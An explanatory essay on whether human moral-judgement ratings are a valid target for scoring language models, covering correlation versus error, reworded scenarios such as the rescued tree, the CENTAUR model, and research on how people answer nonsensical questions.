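# Stimulus validity in comparisons of AI models with people

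## What does a human baseline measure, and what makes a scenario valid?

Researchers often test an artificial intelligence (AI) model by giving it questions that people have also answered, and scoring how close its answers come to theirs. In research on moral judgement the questions are usually scenarios: short texts, often a single sentence, that describe what someone did and ask for a rating. The comparison rests on an assumption about the people, namely that they understood the scenario and that their ratings express the judgement the researcher wants to study. Stimulus validity is the degree to which a scenario meets that assumption. ("Stimulus" is the psychologist's word for whatever an experimenter puts in front of a participant.)

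The idea matters in a dispute over how well large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reproduce people's moral judgements. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate one of the disputed scenarios, "Person X rescued an injured kitten from a tree", from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating was 3.05. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the scenario 3.78. A separate group of people gave a reworded version, "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", an average of 0.80, but the model's rating fell only to 3.61.

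If the aim is to match people, the correct answer to the reworded sentence is 0.80 by definition. But it's not obvious that anyone thinks rescuing a tree from a kitten is a slightly good deed. The ratings behind that average varied widely, and a scale from −4 to +4 has no option for "I can't tell what happened here", so confused participants may well have picked something near the middle. Perhaps the best answer is to question the sentence. Whether the 2.8-point gap is a mistake by the model depends on what the 0.80 measures.

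### Human-level and human-like

A human baseline is the set of people's answers to the same items the model is given. Researchers use these answers to compute a human target, usually the average rating, that the model has to match.

Human baselines can test whether a model is "human-level" or whether it is "human-like", a distinction that Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A human-level model matches or exceeds people's accuracy, while a human-like model answers as people do, with similar errors, uncertainty and spread of opinion. A program that solves equations by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like. It can also score higher than a human-like model, which makes mistakes where people do.

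Mathematics determines the correct answer to an equation, and the human baseline only measures how good people are at finding it. Moral permissibility and humour have no such outside standard. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that people's answers have to be the standard for subjective questions like these, and that scoring a model against one fixed "correct" label is misguided. This seems right, but it means that when a badly worded moral scenario confuses people, their confusion becomes part of the standard used to score the model. A confusingly worded equation lowers people's scores but doesn't change the correct answer.

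Researchers want models that can stand in for participants largely because people are slow and expensive to study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists lower costs, larger samples, longer questionnaires and access to hard-to-reach groups among the hoped-for benefits. Researchers can also use a model to try out a draft question or an early hypothesis before paying any participants.

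### Mean, spread, error and correlation

Most of the argument depends on a few statistics. The table shows how people and two invented models rated five invented acts on the same scale, from −4 to +4.

| Act | People's mean | People's standard deviation | Model A | A's error | Model B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a bicycle | −2 | 1.2 | −4 | 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads a sister's diary | −1 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
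| Eats a steak | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holds a door open | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives blood | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The human target is the mean, or ordinary average, of people's answers. The standard deviation measures how far the answers spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it is 0 if everyone agrees. It matters because the mean alone can hide disagreement. If half the sample answered −3 to the steak scenario and the other half +3, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 3. The models would then have to reproduce a neutral view that no one in the sample holds. For comparison, participants who picked one of the nine whole numbers at random would produce a standard deviation of about 2.6.

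Model error is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the target. It averages 1.2 points for Model A and 0.5 for Model B.

Correlation, written *r*, measures something else: whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line. With people's means as *x* and a model's ratings as *y*,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

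The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. For Model B the formula gives 10/√(10 × 11.2), or .94. Model A scores 1, even though it misses four of the five targets, because each of its ratings is exactly double the human mean and doubling every rating doesn't change *r*. Adding two points to every rating wouldn't change it either. Model A therefore ranks higher on correlation, even though Model B has much lower error.

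Real models can also rank differently on correlation and error. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared four models with a representative American sample on 144 moral scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people, .97, but Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (the average of the squared distances, which gives large misses more weight), at 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about three quarters of a scale point for Qwen and one point for GPT-5.

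### The correlation of .95

The dispute goes back to *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short article that Dillion, Tandon and colleagues published in July 2023. They collected moral scenarios from five published papers, with acts ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, 16 scenarios as examples and had it rate 464 others. Its ratings had a correlation of .95 with people's average ratings. In the one dataset where they could split the participants by gender and age, the correlation stayed above .93 in every group. They also checked whether the model had simply memorised the scenarios, and concluded that it had not.

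They called the finding "just one anecdote" and suggested that morality might be an easy case because many moral judgements depend on features that a text states openly, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. They found that GPT-3.5's judgements diverged from people's where intuitions compete. Participants condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team and GPT-3.5 did not, while GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They also warned that language models approximate average judgements better than they capture variation.

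A correlation of .95 is less impressive than it looks, at least taken alone. A model that only sorted the five invented acts into bad, neutral and good, answering −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3, would have a correlation with people of 18/√(10 × 36), which is also .95. When a set mixes kind acts with cruel ones, getting the sign right can produce most of the correlation. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was doing anything so crude, because the 464 real scenarios are a much larger and more varied set.

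Later work suggests that the worry is fair. A team led by Matthew Grizzard compared GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations, and Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises the results. The correlations were high, but 52 of the 60 situations showed clear gaps between model and people. Much like Model A, the models rated bad acts as worse than people did and good or neutral ones as better. Their answers were also less varied. One model used nine different scores across all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Even close agreement would not show how the model arrives at its ratings. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, considers it a fallacy to infer shared mechanisms from matching answers.

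### What makes a scenario valid

None of these statistics tests whether the human target is itself valid. Psychologists have long asked the same question about their own tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer, for example, is a valid measure of temperature because changes in temperature make the mercury expand or contract.

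AI researchers have adopted the related notion of construct validity, the degree to which a score on a benchmark (a standard test for models) supports claims about the ability or trait the benchmark is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Only 32.4% compared results with a human baseline.

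Stimulus validity applies the same demand to a single scenario, which should make people form the judgement that the researcher means to measure. The scenario with the kitten in the tree does this well, because people picture a small good deed and rate it. With the tree and the injured kitten, one participant might imagine a sapling being clawed, another might assume it is a joke, and a third might click near the middle and move on. Their ratings would then differ for reasons that have little to do with how they judge right and wrong.

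Several properties of a scenario affect its validity, and they are easy to confuse. The reworded scenarios from Schröder and colleagues illustrate each one.

Clarity is how easily people can tell what situation a scenario describes. "Person X ran on the course during the marathon in order to win" uses plain words about an ordinary event, but it leaves out whether Person X was a registered runner or slipped onto the course, so it could describe either racing or cheating. People's mean was 1.22, with a standard deviation of 2.68.

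A scenario is coherent if a reader can picture it as stated, however unlikely it is. Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten fails this test, or comes very close to failing, because "rescue from" requires a danger and an injured kitten is not much of a danger to a tree. The reader has to invent something to make the sentence work.

A situation is plausible if people think it could really happen. "Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in" is absurd, since people don't know a mosquito's age or hold elevators for mosquitoes. Dillion and colleagues (2026) cite it, along with the rescued tree, as an example of semantic incoherence. That label seems hasty, because one can picture the door, the insect and the person pressing the button without adding anything to the scenario. People rated the act mildly ethical on average (1.22), which makes sense if they were glad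 to keep the mosquito out.

A contested item is one that people understand in the same way but judge differently. The most likely example is "Person X worked on a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners". Its mean was −1.35 and its standard deviation was 2.93, the largest of all the scenarios in the study and more than random answering would be expected to produce, so the ratings must have clustered towards both ends of the scale. Real disagreement about punishment would produce this pattern, and so, to some extent, would hasty reading, because a participant who took "rightfully" for "wrongfully" would answer at the opposite end. Contestedness isn't a defect in a scenario, because the disagreement reflects differing moral judgements, but it is a problem for anyone who reduces the answers to a mean and grades a model against it.

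The standard deviations for these four scenarios are all between 2.1 and 2.9, so you can't tell from a wide spread which problem a scenario has. Validity also depends on what the scenario is meant to measure. The mosquito sentence might be a decent test of whether people extend moral concern to insects, but it is a poor test of how they feel about being rude to the neighbours.

### Rewordings and paraphrases

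Changing the words of a scenario can test a model in two opposite ways, depending on whether the meaning changes too.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the answer should not change. Schröder and colleagues paraphrased some items only to give them a common format, turning "You see a man lashing his pony with a whip" into a sentence about Person X. If a model's rating changes sharply after a paraphrase like that, something other than the meaning caused it, and the researcher hardly needs new human data to conclude this.

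A meaning-altering rewording changes what happens in the scenario, so the model's answer should change by about as much as people's answers do. This tests whether the model responds to a sentence's meaning or only to its resemblance to familiar text. Both this test and the paraphrase test are needed, because a model that ignored every small edit would pass the paraphrase test but fail this one, and a model that reacted to every edit might do the opposite.

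The rewording test is also the more fragile test, because each new sentence needs new human ratings. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the 2023 scenarios and found that models agreed with people much less, but that finding relies on 30 new averages, including the 0.80 for the rescued tree. Some of those averages are less doubtful than the tree's. One rewording changes a single letter in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", so that it ends "to shave him". The new version is a little redundant, but it describes an ordinary event. People's mean rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating only moved from −3.90 to −3.82, which is still close to the worst possible and which the wording can't easily explain.

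## What did the study of reworded moral scenarios find?

GPT-4o-mini rated shaving an elder almost as harshly as shaming an elder. Schröder and colleagues had predicted mistakes like this because they think language models respond to a scenario's wording rather than its meaning. They wrote the 30 reworded scenarios to test this.

### The argument from similar wording

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

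1. A language model learns from text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Companies later train it on people's reactions to its answers, but its input is still a sequence of tokens.
2. We can only expect a machine-learning system to do well on new data if the new data resemble the data it learned from.
3. For a language model, resemblance means similar sequences of tokens. Two sentences can share nearly all their tokens and still mean very different things.
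4. A model that replaces participants has to respond as people do in new experiments, since there is little point in running a study whose result is already known.

They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect even a model that matches people on familiar scenarios to match them on new ones. They mention earlier examples of language models that treated "good" and "bad" as nearly equivalent, and of models that seemed to pass tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs but ignored the detail that a container was transparent. They accept that mistakes with negations and opposites have become rarer as models have grown.

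The third premise is the weakest, because a model may generalise by meaning even if nothing guarantees that it does. Predicting text well might require a model to pick up much of what the text means. Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds like a person to every possible input. If so, every model fails on some input, but the proof doesn't establish whether it fails on ordinary questionnaires.

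So the premise needs evidence. If it is right, a meaning-altering rewording should move people's ratings further than a model's.

### CENTAUR

CENTAUR, one of the four models in the test, was built to imitate participants in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 experiments, with tasks such as picking between two slot machines or remembering a stream of letters. They rewrote each experiment as text and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses.

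CENTAUR's developers claim that it can predict and simulate human behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", and their evidence is substantial. On participants held back from training, CENTAUR beat specialised cognitive models (mathematical models that psychologists write for one kind of task) in all but one experiment. It also beat plain Llama on a familiar task with a new cover story, on a gambling task with an extra option, and on logical reasoning, which the developers kept out of the training data. They ran six further tests, including one on moral decisions.

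"Any experiment" still goes far beyond this. Binz and colleagues say that their data are mostly about learning and decision-making, and that they hope to add social psychology later. CENTAUR also usually has a participant's earlier choices as input when it predicts the next one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) removed those earlier choices in two experiments in *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper. CENTAUR then only matched the specialised models, at roughly half the noise ceiling. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given the random error in the human data. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes another demanding test, in which CENTAUR continues from its own earlier choices instead of a real person's.

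*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Binz and colleagues never gave people the text-only versions of the experiments that CENTAUR reads. This objection is closer to stimulus validity, because the model and the participants responded to different stimuli. The moral scenarios avoid this problem because the models and the participants read the same sentences.

### Thirty pairs

Schröder and colleagues recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to rate the 30 original scenarios and their rewordings. They kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the originals or the rewordings, so nobody could spot an edit by comparing the two.

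GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and CENTAUR got the same instructions as the participants, then some example scenarios with ratings, then the scenarios to rate. The researchers repeated each query ten times and averaged the answers.

The study's instructions told both people and models that some of the behaviours might seem bizarre, that "these are not errors", and that they should assume each act had happened, however unlikely it seemed. Without this warning, a reader could reasonably take "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" for a slip and rate the kind act that the writer probably meant. A model that does so despite the warning is ignoring its instructions. But the warning is less useful for incoherent scenarios than for implausible ones, because assuming that Person X really did rescue a tree from a kitten doesn't help anyone work out what Person X did.

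The table shows eight of the pairs, shortened, with people's standard deviations in brackets. The model is GPT-4o-mini.

| Original → rewording | People, original | Model, original | People, reworded | Model, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 (1.80) | −3.96 | 1.24 (2.07) | −1.59 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 (2.19) | 3.86 | −1.35 (2.93) | 3.81 |
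| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 (1.80) | −3.90 | 0.48 (2.26) | −3.82 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner → key | 3.36 (1.02) | 3.64 | −0.47 (2.04) | 3.74 |
| Drives an hour → a second out of their way to give a friend a lift | 3.14 (1.17) | 3.78 | 3.01 (1.52) | 3.76 |
| Closes the elevator on an elderly neighbor → mosquito | −2.36 (1.78) | −3.47 | 1.22 (2.22) | −3.28 |
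| Rescues an injured kitten from a tree → a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 (1.37) | 3.78 | 0.80 (2.14) | 3.61 |
| Stops his wife leaving home or meeting others → leaving earth or meeting aliens | −3.00 (1.65) | −3.98 | −0.06 (2.47) | −3.67 |

Rewording moved people's average to the other side of zero in eight of the 30 pairs, but never did so for GPT-4o-mini. The model's average error was 0.89 points on the original scenarios and 2.78 on the reworded ones.

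Most of the model's largest errors were not on the absurd sentences. The six largest were on the rightfully convicted prisoners (5.16 points), the runner on the marathon course (5.12), the mosquito (4.50), the shaved elder (4.30), the briefcase key (4.21) and a person who pays off debts before buying food for their children (4.13). The marathon sentence is unclear and the mosquito sentence is silly, but the other four describe things that people could easily do. The error on the rescued tree, 2.81 points, is about average.

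Schröder and colleagues cite the traps as an example of a moral distinction that models overlook. That isn't quite right for GPT-4o-mini, which shifted more on the change from cats to rats than on any other pair. It moved in the same direction as people, but not far enough to approve of killing rats.

People themselves barely reacted to one of the edits. They rated a one-second detour almost as highly as an hour-long one, perhaps because they gave credit for the lift or because some of them missed the change.

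### How far the correlations fell

The next table gives the results for all four models. "Own two sets" is the correlation between a rater's scores for the original scenarios and for the reworded ones. "Average shift" is how far the scores moved between the two, ignoring direction. For people, both figures compare the averages of the two groups.

| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Own two sets | Average shift |
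|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

A model may only need to get the sign right to reach the near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios, and the same concern applies to the .95 correlation from 2023. On average, people rated 16 of the acts as good and 14 as bad, with no average closer to zero than 1.96. A rule that gave every good act a 1 and every bad act a −1 would therefore also correlate at .99 with people's ratings.

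All 30 rewordings brought people's average rating closer to zero. The typical distance from zero fell from 2.9 points to 1.1, so sorting acts into good and bad was no longer enough to do well. Part of the drop in the models' performance therefore reflects a harder test. The models may not have lost an ability they had shown on the originals, because the originals hardly tested for it.

A better baseline is a model that matches people perfectly on the original scenarios and repeats those answers for the reworded ones. Its correlation with people on the reworded scenarios would be .54, the figure in the first row of the table. GPT-4o-mini (.53) and GPT-3.5 (.46) did no better than this. Llama and CENTAUR did slightly better, but with only 30 scenarios the difference could easily be due to chance.

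### Which differences survive correction

The fall in correlation with people was statistically significant for all four models. The results are less uniform for the "own two sets" column, where Schröder and colleagues tested whether each model's figure was higher than people's .54. They used Fisher's transformation, which for two correlations over *n* scenarios gives

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{2/(n-3)}}$$

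With *n* = 30, the difference between CENTAUR's correlation of .83 and people's .54 gives a *z* of about 2.2 and a *p*-value of .015, which would normally count as significant. But this is one of eight comparisons of correlations, and the more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, which raises CENTAUR's to .119 and Llama's from .035 to .277, both well above the usual cut-off of .05. The differences for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini remain significant after the correction.

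For Llama and CENTAUR, the researchers therefore turned to a regression test. They plotted each scenario's reworded rating against its original rating and checked whether a single straight line could describe both people and the model. The Chow test compares that line with two separate ones:

$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{pooled}} - S_{\text{people}} - S_{\text{model}})/2}{(S_{\text{people}} + S_{\text{model}})/56}$$

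Each *S* is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line fitted to them. The 56 is the number of points (60) minus the number of values needed to draw two lines (4). Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (*F* = 5.47, *p* = .007) and CENTAUR (*F* = 6.36, *p* = .003). So these models responded to the edits differently from people, but that doesn't mean they ignored the edits.

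If similar wording settled the ratings, none of the four models' ratings should have moved much, because all four read the same edited sentences. That fits GPT-4o-mini well, but it doesn't explain why CENTAUR's ratings moved three times as far, or why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini reacted to different scenarios. The safer conclusion is that researchers could infer very little from any model's close agreement with people on the original scenarios about its agreement on the reworded ones. That is enough to support the advice from Schröder and colleagues to check a model against human answers again for every new use.

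The result is worse for CENTAUR's claim than for the others. Training on ten million human choices gave it no visible advantage over the Llama model it came from. The strange sentences are also a weak defence, since a claim about any experiment covers badly written ones too. If confused participants click near the middle of the scale, a model that simulates their behaviour should do the same.

### Newer models

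All of these models are now old. The GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024. Bielefeld University's record of the paper by Schröder and colleagues lists a preprint but no journal version.

Dillion and colleagues have since run the same 60 scenarios on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B. Averaged over the four models, the error was still 1.08 points higher on the rewordings than on the originals (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.47). GPT-4o-mini's gap in the first study was 1.89 points, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and the human ratings were different. It's also impossible to tell from the pooled average how much of the remaining gap is due to GPT-5. Dillion and colleagues also asked people how confusing each scenario was, and they rated the rewordings much more confusing than the originals.

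## What do people do when a scenario makes no sense?

The rating scale has no option for "I don't follow", so a participant who finds a scenario confusing still has to pick a number. Whether that makes the human ratings a poor target for comparison depends on how people choose the number. Psychologists have studied this for decades, often by asking people nonsensical questions.

### Bizarre questions

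In 1980 the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked young children questions such as "Is red heavier than yellow?" and "Is milk bigger than water?" They also described two flies crawling up a wall and asked which fly got to the top first. They designed the questions to be meaningless, but the children answered them with little difficulty, as The Skeptic's *Is a Grey heavier than a Green?* recounts. This was a problem for developmental psychologists, who had been treating children's answers to odd-sounding questions as evidence of how children think.

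Perhaps the children couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, checked this with 5- to 8-year-olds. Half of their nonsensical questions were closed, meaning that they called for a yes or a no, and half were open. Waterman (2024), in *From the archive*, gives "What do feet have for breakfast?" as an example of an open one. The children tried to answer three quarters of the closed nonsensical questions but only a small proportion of the open ones. Three weeks later the researchers asked the same children which questions were silly, and the children were nearly always right. A second experiment showed that it made no difference whether a closed question compared two things, as in asking whether a jumper is angrier than a tree. (The consensus was that jumpers are angrier.)

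So the children answered questions that they knew were silly, as long as the format made answering easy. A rating scale is also a closed question, with nine answers instead of two. Unlike a yes/no question, it has a midpoint, which some people may choose when they have no real answer. But if adults behave at all like these children, the fact that participants rated the rescued tree is no evidence that they understood it.

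Adults are better than children at admitting that they don't know, but they don't always do it. When 23 adults heard two short stories and were then asked yes/no questions that the stories didn't answer, just over a fifth of them said yes or no anyway. Adults can also do worse than children. Ohio State University's *Adults Look For Intended Meanings In Messages, Kids Interpret Them Literally* (2001) describes a study in which researchers asked "Do you see with your ears?" Children usually said no, but some adults said yes, apparently because they were looking for a metaphor. In *Language versus logic*, Smith, Winer and Rasnake (1987) found that adults as well as children were easily misled by questions that seemed to demand a choice between two options when both were correct.

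### Ages of captains and opinions on imaginary laws

The best-known example comes from school arithmetic. Around 1980, a mathematics-teaching institute in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the two numbers. This was somewhat reasonable, because a problem with two numbers in a maths lesson nearly always has an answer that you get by combining them, and 36 is a believable age for a captain.

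Adults do something similar in opinion surveys. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments at around the same time, using real laws so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, such as the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion on that act. The figure dropped to about 10% when the question mentioned the possibility of having no opinion. Schuman and Presser concluded that many of these people had guessed from the name what the law would do and given a sensible opinion on their guess, rather than answering at random.

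For moral scenarios, the guessing matters more than the percentages. The opinions may have been sincere, but each respondent had partly made up the law they were judging, so two people who both said "favour" may have favoured different things. The same could happen with the tree and the injured kitten if participants picture different events and so give honest moral ratings of different acts.

In all these cases, respondents assume that the person asking has a reason for the question. *The class inclusion question* applies this idea to a task of the psychologist Jean Piaget's, in which a child sees, for instance, five daisies and three roses and has to say whether there are more daisies or more flowers. Young children often say daisies. According to the article, children look for a reading that makes the question relevant, one whose answer would provide what the questioner seems to want.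 Their development limits which readings they can find. It makes sense to ask whether there are more daisies or more roses, so a child may well answer that question instead.

If respondents reason about the questioner, their answers should depend on who is asking, and this seems to be true. Waterman reports that people were more likely to admit they didn't know something about an event when they believed the interviewer didn't know what had happened either.

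Participants in an online psychology study know that a researcher chose each sentence and is paying them to rate it. Schröder and colleagues also warned their participants that odd wording was no mistake. This implies that "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" describes some act they can judge, but they have to come up with that act themselves.

### People who don't notice

Some respondents notice that something is odd and construct a meaning, but others never notice. Most people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" reply "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated this "Moses illusion", warned participants that some questions might be distorted and still got answers like "two" 52.3% of the time. The illusion is stronger when the false name is closer in meaning to the true one, and it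 disappeared when Erickson and Mattson asked about Nixon instead of Moses.

One possible explanation is that people again assume a sensible questioner, so they notice the wrong name but politely answer the question the asker must have meant. Another is that they don't care enough to read carefully. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested both. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and explained that "can't say" was the correct response to any question without an answer. The students still gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the distorted questions. In a second experiment with 200 people online, the figure was 52% even when the researchers counted only questions for which the participant could supply the right name afterwards.

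Financial incentives for accuracy barely helped. In a third experiment, with 315 students, some gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They gave 8.1 Moses-type answers out of a possible 20, compared with 9.6 for students without the incentive. The number of correct answers didn't rise significantly.

Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that neither politeness nor lack of motivation explains the Moses illusion. An older proposal fits their results better: people check only whether the parts of a question roughly match what they remember, and Moses, animals and an ark match closely enough. Adding a "this makes no sense" button to a survey would therefore help only the participants who notice a problem. People who had that option every time still missed the distortion in roughly half of the distorted questions.

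Many of the reworded moral scenarios are more like Moses than like Nixon. A hurried reader can take "shave" for "shame" or "rightfully" for "wrongfully". The rescued tree is an extreme case because it contains exactly the same words as the original. Someone who skims the sentence and picks up "rescued", "tree" and "injured kitten" can picture the ordinary scene. (The elderly mosquito is closer to Nixon, since few people would mistake it for a neighbour.) Participants who misread in this way wouldn't report any confusion, because the sentence would seem clear to them.

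### Weighing a message against a slip

Other readers notice the odd wording and decide that the writer meant something else. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, treat this as a sensible inference rather than a failure to read. Their theory is called noisy-channel comprehension because the reader's task resembles recovering a message from a noisy telephone line. A good reader allows for errors in both the writing and the reading of a sentence.

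Let $s_p$ be the sentence that the reader perceives and $s_i$ a sentence that the writer might have intended. The theory then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i) \times P(s_i \to s_p)$$

The probability that the writer intended a given sentence is proportional to the product of $P(s_i)$, how likely anyone was to mean that sentence, and $P(s_i \to s_p)$, how likely it was to end up as the sentence on the page through a slip. The reader compares the candidates, including the literal one, and settles on the most probable.

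Gibson and colleagues gave people sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked questions such as whether the daughter received something. The literal answer is no. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025), people answered such questions literally only about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for sensible versions of the sentences. For sentences like "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", the figure was about 60%.

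The theory predicts a difference in that direction. The candle sentence could be a normal sentence that has lost the word "to", whereas the daughter sentence could be a normal sentence to which someone accidentally added "to". Accidentally dropping "to" is more likely than accidentally adding it, because a sentence has only a few words to lose, while an added word could come from the whole vocabulary.

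Whether people repair a sentence also depends on the sentences around it. Gibson and colleagues found that people made more repairs when they perceived more errors in those sentences, and fewer when strange meanings were common. But the experiments they compared to test the effect of strange meanings differed in length and had different participants, who might have used different strategies. *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation* (Chen, Washington and Gibson, 2025) repeated that test while controlling for both problems, and still found that people who had seen more implausible sentences were more likely to read them literally.

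But readers don't repair everything. They almost always take "The ball kicked the girl" literally, although swapping two nouns would fix it. Poppels and Levy (2016), in *Structure-sensitive Noise Inference*, asked 60 people about sentences such as "The package fell from the floor to the table", which makes sense if "from" and "to" are swapped. People repaired these substantially more often than sentences that needed two nouns swapped. Readers seem to find it believable that a writer would mix up two small grammatical words, but not "girl" and "ball".

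Bader and Meng found much the same in German, where "the" has different forms for subjects and objects and a writer could mix those up. They then asked 36 people to answer a question about each implausible sentence and to correct it. For ordinary active and passive sentences, participants answered most of the questions literally. But when correcting those same sentences, they swapped the nouns 78% of the time for active sentences and 80% for passive ones, so they evidently knew what the sentences ought to say. Bader and Meng's explanation is that people in an experiment assume the odd sentence is deliberate, so they answer it as it stands until someone asks them to fix it.

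### The tree and the injured kitten

The formula can be applied to the rescued tree by comparing two candidates. *K* is the ordinary message, that Person X rescued an injured kitten from a tree, and *T* is the literal one, that Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten. Since a writer who means *T* will nearly always write *T*, the odds in favour of a repair are roughly

$$\frac{P(K)}{P(T)} \times P(K \to T)$$

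Suppose the sentence arrives in a text message from a friend. As an invented example, people might mean *K* ten thousand times as often as *T*, and might jumble the words of *K* in this way once in a thousand attempts. The odds are then 10,000 × 0.001, or ten to one, in favour of *K*, and the reader should repair the sentence with about 91% confidence.

If the same sentence appears in a survey that has warned its readers about bizarre behaviours, they know that a researcher might well write *T* deliberately, so *K* may be only a hundred times as likely. The odds become 100 × 0.001, or one to ten, and the probability of a repair falls to about 9%. If readers also believe the assurance that nothing is an error, the chance of a slip by the writer should drop, which lowers the probability of a repair further.

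Two features of the study by Schröder and colleagues favour the literal reading. The repair involves exchanging nouns, which readers are reluctant to do, and participants saw the rewordings with no originals among them. But readers can also repair the sentence by moving only the word "from". "Person X rescued from a tree an injured kitten" is stiff but grammatical. Warning participants doesn't prevent repairs either. Bader and Meng told their 36 participants to expect implausible sentences, yet the participants answered only 53.9% of questions correctly when the sentence put its object before its subject, a rarer order in German that makes it tempting to swap small words. Readers can also misread a sentence even when assured that the writer made no mistake. A fair guess is that some of Schröder's participants, but fewer than half, rated the ordinary kitten rescue.

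### Four routes to a rating

Participants could have arrived at a rating for the rescued tree in at least four ways.

| Response | What the participant does | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Reads or reconstructs the sentence as the ordinary kitten rescue | About 3, as for the original |
| Literal reading | Imagines a tree in danger from a kitten | Positive for someone who values the tree, negative for someone who pities the kitten |
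| Joke | Decides that the sentence isn't serious | Almost anything |
| Midpoint | Gives up on working out what happened | 0 |

Only people who read the sentence literally are morally judging the act it describes. Those who repair it into something more sensible are judging a different act. A rating of 0, the midpoint, is ambiguous, because some people who choose it will have understood the sentence and decided that saving a tree from a kitten is morally neutral.

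Yes/no comprehension questions pose a smaller version of the same problem. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, studied people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. These people may guess more often than other readers. If 80% of a group's answers are literal, the other 20% could all be repairs, with no guessing. The group would get the same score if it made no repairs but guessed on 40% of the questions, and half of those guesses happened to be literal.

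Ryskin and colleagues therefore used a mixture model, which assumes that people either read the sentence or guessed at random for each answer, and estimates how often each happened. After the model accounted for guessing, participants with aphasia still repaired more sentences than healthy participants did. The researchers could estimate how often people guessed because each person responded to several types of sentence. For the rescued tree, the published results include only a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 2.14.

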